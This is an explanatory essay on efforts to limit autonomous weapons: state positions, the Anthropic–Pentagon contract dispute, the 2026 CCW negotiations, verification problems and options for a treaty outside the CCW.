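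China gives up little by supporting a ban. In 2018 its diplomats said they had in mind weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, and the Harpy would fall outside the definition because it doesn't learn.

Armies' behavior under pressure is better evidence than these statements. Russia has probably used drones that choose their own targets, and Ukraine has tested some despite its stated rule. France hasn't had to fight a long war against an enemy with strong jamming, so nobody knows how well its policy would hold in one.

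### What AI companies refuse to allow

Companies can also set limits through their contracts. The best-known attempt led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

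Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude in this way, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. As of April, Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon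 contracts, though later rulings or negotiations may have changed this.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Yet a supplier is entitled to say that its product isn't safe for a particular use, as an engine maker might. Company limits are weak in practice because the customer can switch to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It published contract language that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the restriction depends heavily on the government's own rules.

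AI companies' limits on the use of their models have little effect on small drones, which don't need a large language model to recognise targets. These models are more useful for planning attacks, sorting intelligence and writing code. Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to a Guardian report from September 2026 in which Anthropic said that Russian developers had used AI to build software for attack drones. A developer who hides the purpose of the code may get help that the company would refuse if it knew the purpose.

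### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

An international treaty would not depend on one supplier or one defence secretary. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts prepared elements for a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They finished on 5 September 2026 with a report that every participating state accepted. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the law, and sets out restrictions on weapons that can't comply.

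Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the report before accepting it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the need for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law, so it leaves out the human rights law that limits police use of force.

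One provision shows how hard it is to draft rules by consensus. In December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS was considering a text that said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. By September the chair had removed the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it to keep the talks alive.

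The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By September, a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128) supported negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

Russia had already used this power in the week before the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". It mainly objected to the European Union, an observer that often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia also blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day.

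The proposed task became steadily weaker once the discussion began. The table follows Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
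| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last change removed both the commitment to negotiate and the promise that the result would include prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent of binding rules.

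The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol only after drafting ends. A single state can block that decision too.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, sees it as a victory for Russia and the United States. The evidence better supports Løvold's view, since the supporters gave up the central part of their proposal and got no promise in return. They did keep a binding protocol possible, and another forum could use whatever text the experts produce.

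### Is existing law enough?

Treaty supporters argue that existing law was written without automated target selection in mind. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants to go beyond existing law by barring these weapons from targeting people and allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

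The ICRC also worries that if armies develop weapons that find and attack people, the weapons could be used away from the battlefield. Police forces could acquire them, even though human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort, and so could criminals and armed groups.

The objectors reply that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. bdnews24 (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. On this view, it is already illegal to use a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a broader ban would also prohibit weapons that can. American diplomats add that autonomy may help armies obey the law. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, calls using new technology for humanitarian and security benefits one of the principal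 challenges.

Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that its references to human control create no new legal standard. Its delegate also said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the work should not be a step toward a binding treaty and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. All these countries make weapons, so they have an interest in avoiding new restrictions, but this doesn't make their legal arguments wrong.

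They are right that much of the draft restates existing law. Their argument is weaker against the ICRC's two additional limits, which would change what commanders may do. The question there is whether commanders can be trusted to apply general principles to each attack, or need a simple rule that also forbids some otherwise lawful attacks. The history of anti-personnel mines is a reason to prefer the simple rule, because the mines killed and maimed many civilians before the 1997 ban even though the law already prohibited their indiscriminate use.

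A simple rule can also produce odd results. The ICRC's wording would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with three soldiers inside, but not to search for the same soldiers once they had climbed out. This distinction is easier to defend as a way to protect civilians and soldiers who surrender than as a way to save combatants' lives, because software can recognise a tank much more reliably than a person's status or intentions.

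### What could inspectors verify?

Nuclear arms control often relied on physical differences between weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a detector to compare the neutrons that the warheads gave off. An army can change a drone's software in minutes, but it can't change a missile's neutron pattern as easily. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no equivalent test that could reliably reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

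Sampling would help only a little. Suppose 5% of an army's drones secretly carry prohibited software. If inspectors could recognise it and examined n drones at random, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ

or about 95% for 59 drones. That sounds encouraging, but the army could install the software after the inspectors left. Inspectors would also need access to code that governments treat as secret, as Turkey's statement makes clear. Even with full access, they might find that a drone uses the same recognition program whether a person selects the target or the software does.

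Particular attacks may be easier to investigate afterwards. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would reduce the record to a short digital fingerprint, which the army would give to an outside body at once. If someone later accused the army of an unlawful attack, it could open the record to investigators. Even a tiny change to the record would produce a different fingerprint, so the army couldn't secretly rewrite it.

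This method could prove that a record was unchanged, but not that it was true when the army made it. It also would not reveal attacks that the army never recorded. It therefore works best for a government that wants to prove its innocence, and is much weaker against one that intends to cheat.

Investigators can also examine wreckage, which showed that the V2U and Zaporizhzhia drones had no radio links. So if an army broke a rule requiring certain drones to carry a working link, it would leave physical evidence. But a link doesn't prove that anyone was watching, and a drone with one may still attack by itself when jamming blocks the signal.

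Limits on numbers, size or bases would be easier to monitor than limits on autonomy, and satellites could help track larger aircraft and ships. But they would also restrict remotely piloted systems, so armies would give up useful weapons under human control to restrict those without it.

Some bans can work despite weak verification. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any inspection system, and no army is known to have used them widely since. But armies had little need for such lasers. They expect much more from autonomous weapons, so each government would have a stronger reason to cheat on a ban and to suspect its rivals of cheating.

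### Which limits have the best chance?

The proposals address different dangers, and some depend much less than others on reading a weapon's software.

| Limit | What it would prevent | How a breach might come to light | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Weapons that search for soldiers or civilians | Target types stored in wreckage, or video of an attack | An army can say that a pilot chose the target |
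| Only objects that are military by nature | Autonomous attacks on buses, bridges or petrol stations | The kinds of object that weapons hit | Software can mistake a bus for a military lorry |
| Limits on area and duration | Long searches through places that nobody has checked | Flight records, or wreckage far outside a declared area | The settings are easy to change |
| Incident agreement | Dangerous encounters between rivals in peacetime | Each side watches the other's behaviour | It offers little protection once a war begins |

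A ban on targeting people is the easiest to explain and has a model in the ban on anti-personnel mines. It would have prohibited the reported quadcopter attack near Bakhmut. But small groups of infantry are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so both armies would be giving up a capability they want. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out an autonomous attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, since a petrol station can become a military objective only through its use, purpose or location.

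Armies can more easily accept limits on area and duration, because commanders also want to know where their weapons are. The Pentagon's directive already includes a general version of these limits. A treaty could hardly set one number for every weapon, because the risk depends so much on where the weapon is used. Governments would probably have to set the limits during weapons reviews, and outsiders would have to trust them.

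An incident agreement would regulate behaviour instead of software. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their ships and aircraft. It required both sides to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, warn of dangerous exercises in advance, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to discuss complaints, which kept many of the complaints out of politics.

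Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement could, for example, require drones on patrol to keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, and a government whose drone malfunctioned to notify the other side at once. In the earlier patrol-boat example, a quick message would not prove that the sinking was an accident, but it would be easier to believe if the government had a record of honestly reporting smaller malfunctions.

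An agreement that drones keep their distance is the most realistic option for rivals such as the United States and China, because each side could see whether the other's drones complied without either having to reveal its code. It would still depend on good faith. In February 1988, with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement in force, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. A drone would also respond to a signal from an approaching captain only if its designers had programmed it to recognise the signal.

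States that want stronger rules can also negotiate outside the CCW. In March 2026 the chair of the expert talks warned that some might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree, according to Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others in November to prepare a parallel process. The models are the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated among themselves. States signed the mine ban only 14 months after Canada's first invitation.

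The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it can adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. The Assembly adopted it within a week, by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons might find a similar majority. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

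However, votes don't bind countries that refuse to join a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey, which make or use these weapons, would probably stay out. A treaty could still affect them indirectly. The United States never joined the mine ban but hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards. Members could also refuse to sell parts for prohibited weapons or to host them on their territory.

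Such restraint can be fragile. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the mine ban because they fear Russia, which never joined it. A small country on Russia's border could find autonomous drones even more useful than mines, since they would partly make up for its shortage of soldiers. A treaty on autonomous weapons that did not include Russia would therefore be hardest to sustain in the countries most likely to have to fight Russia.
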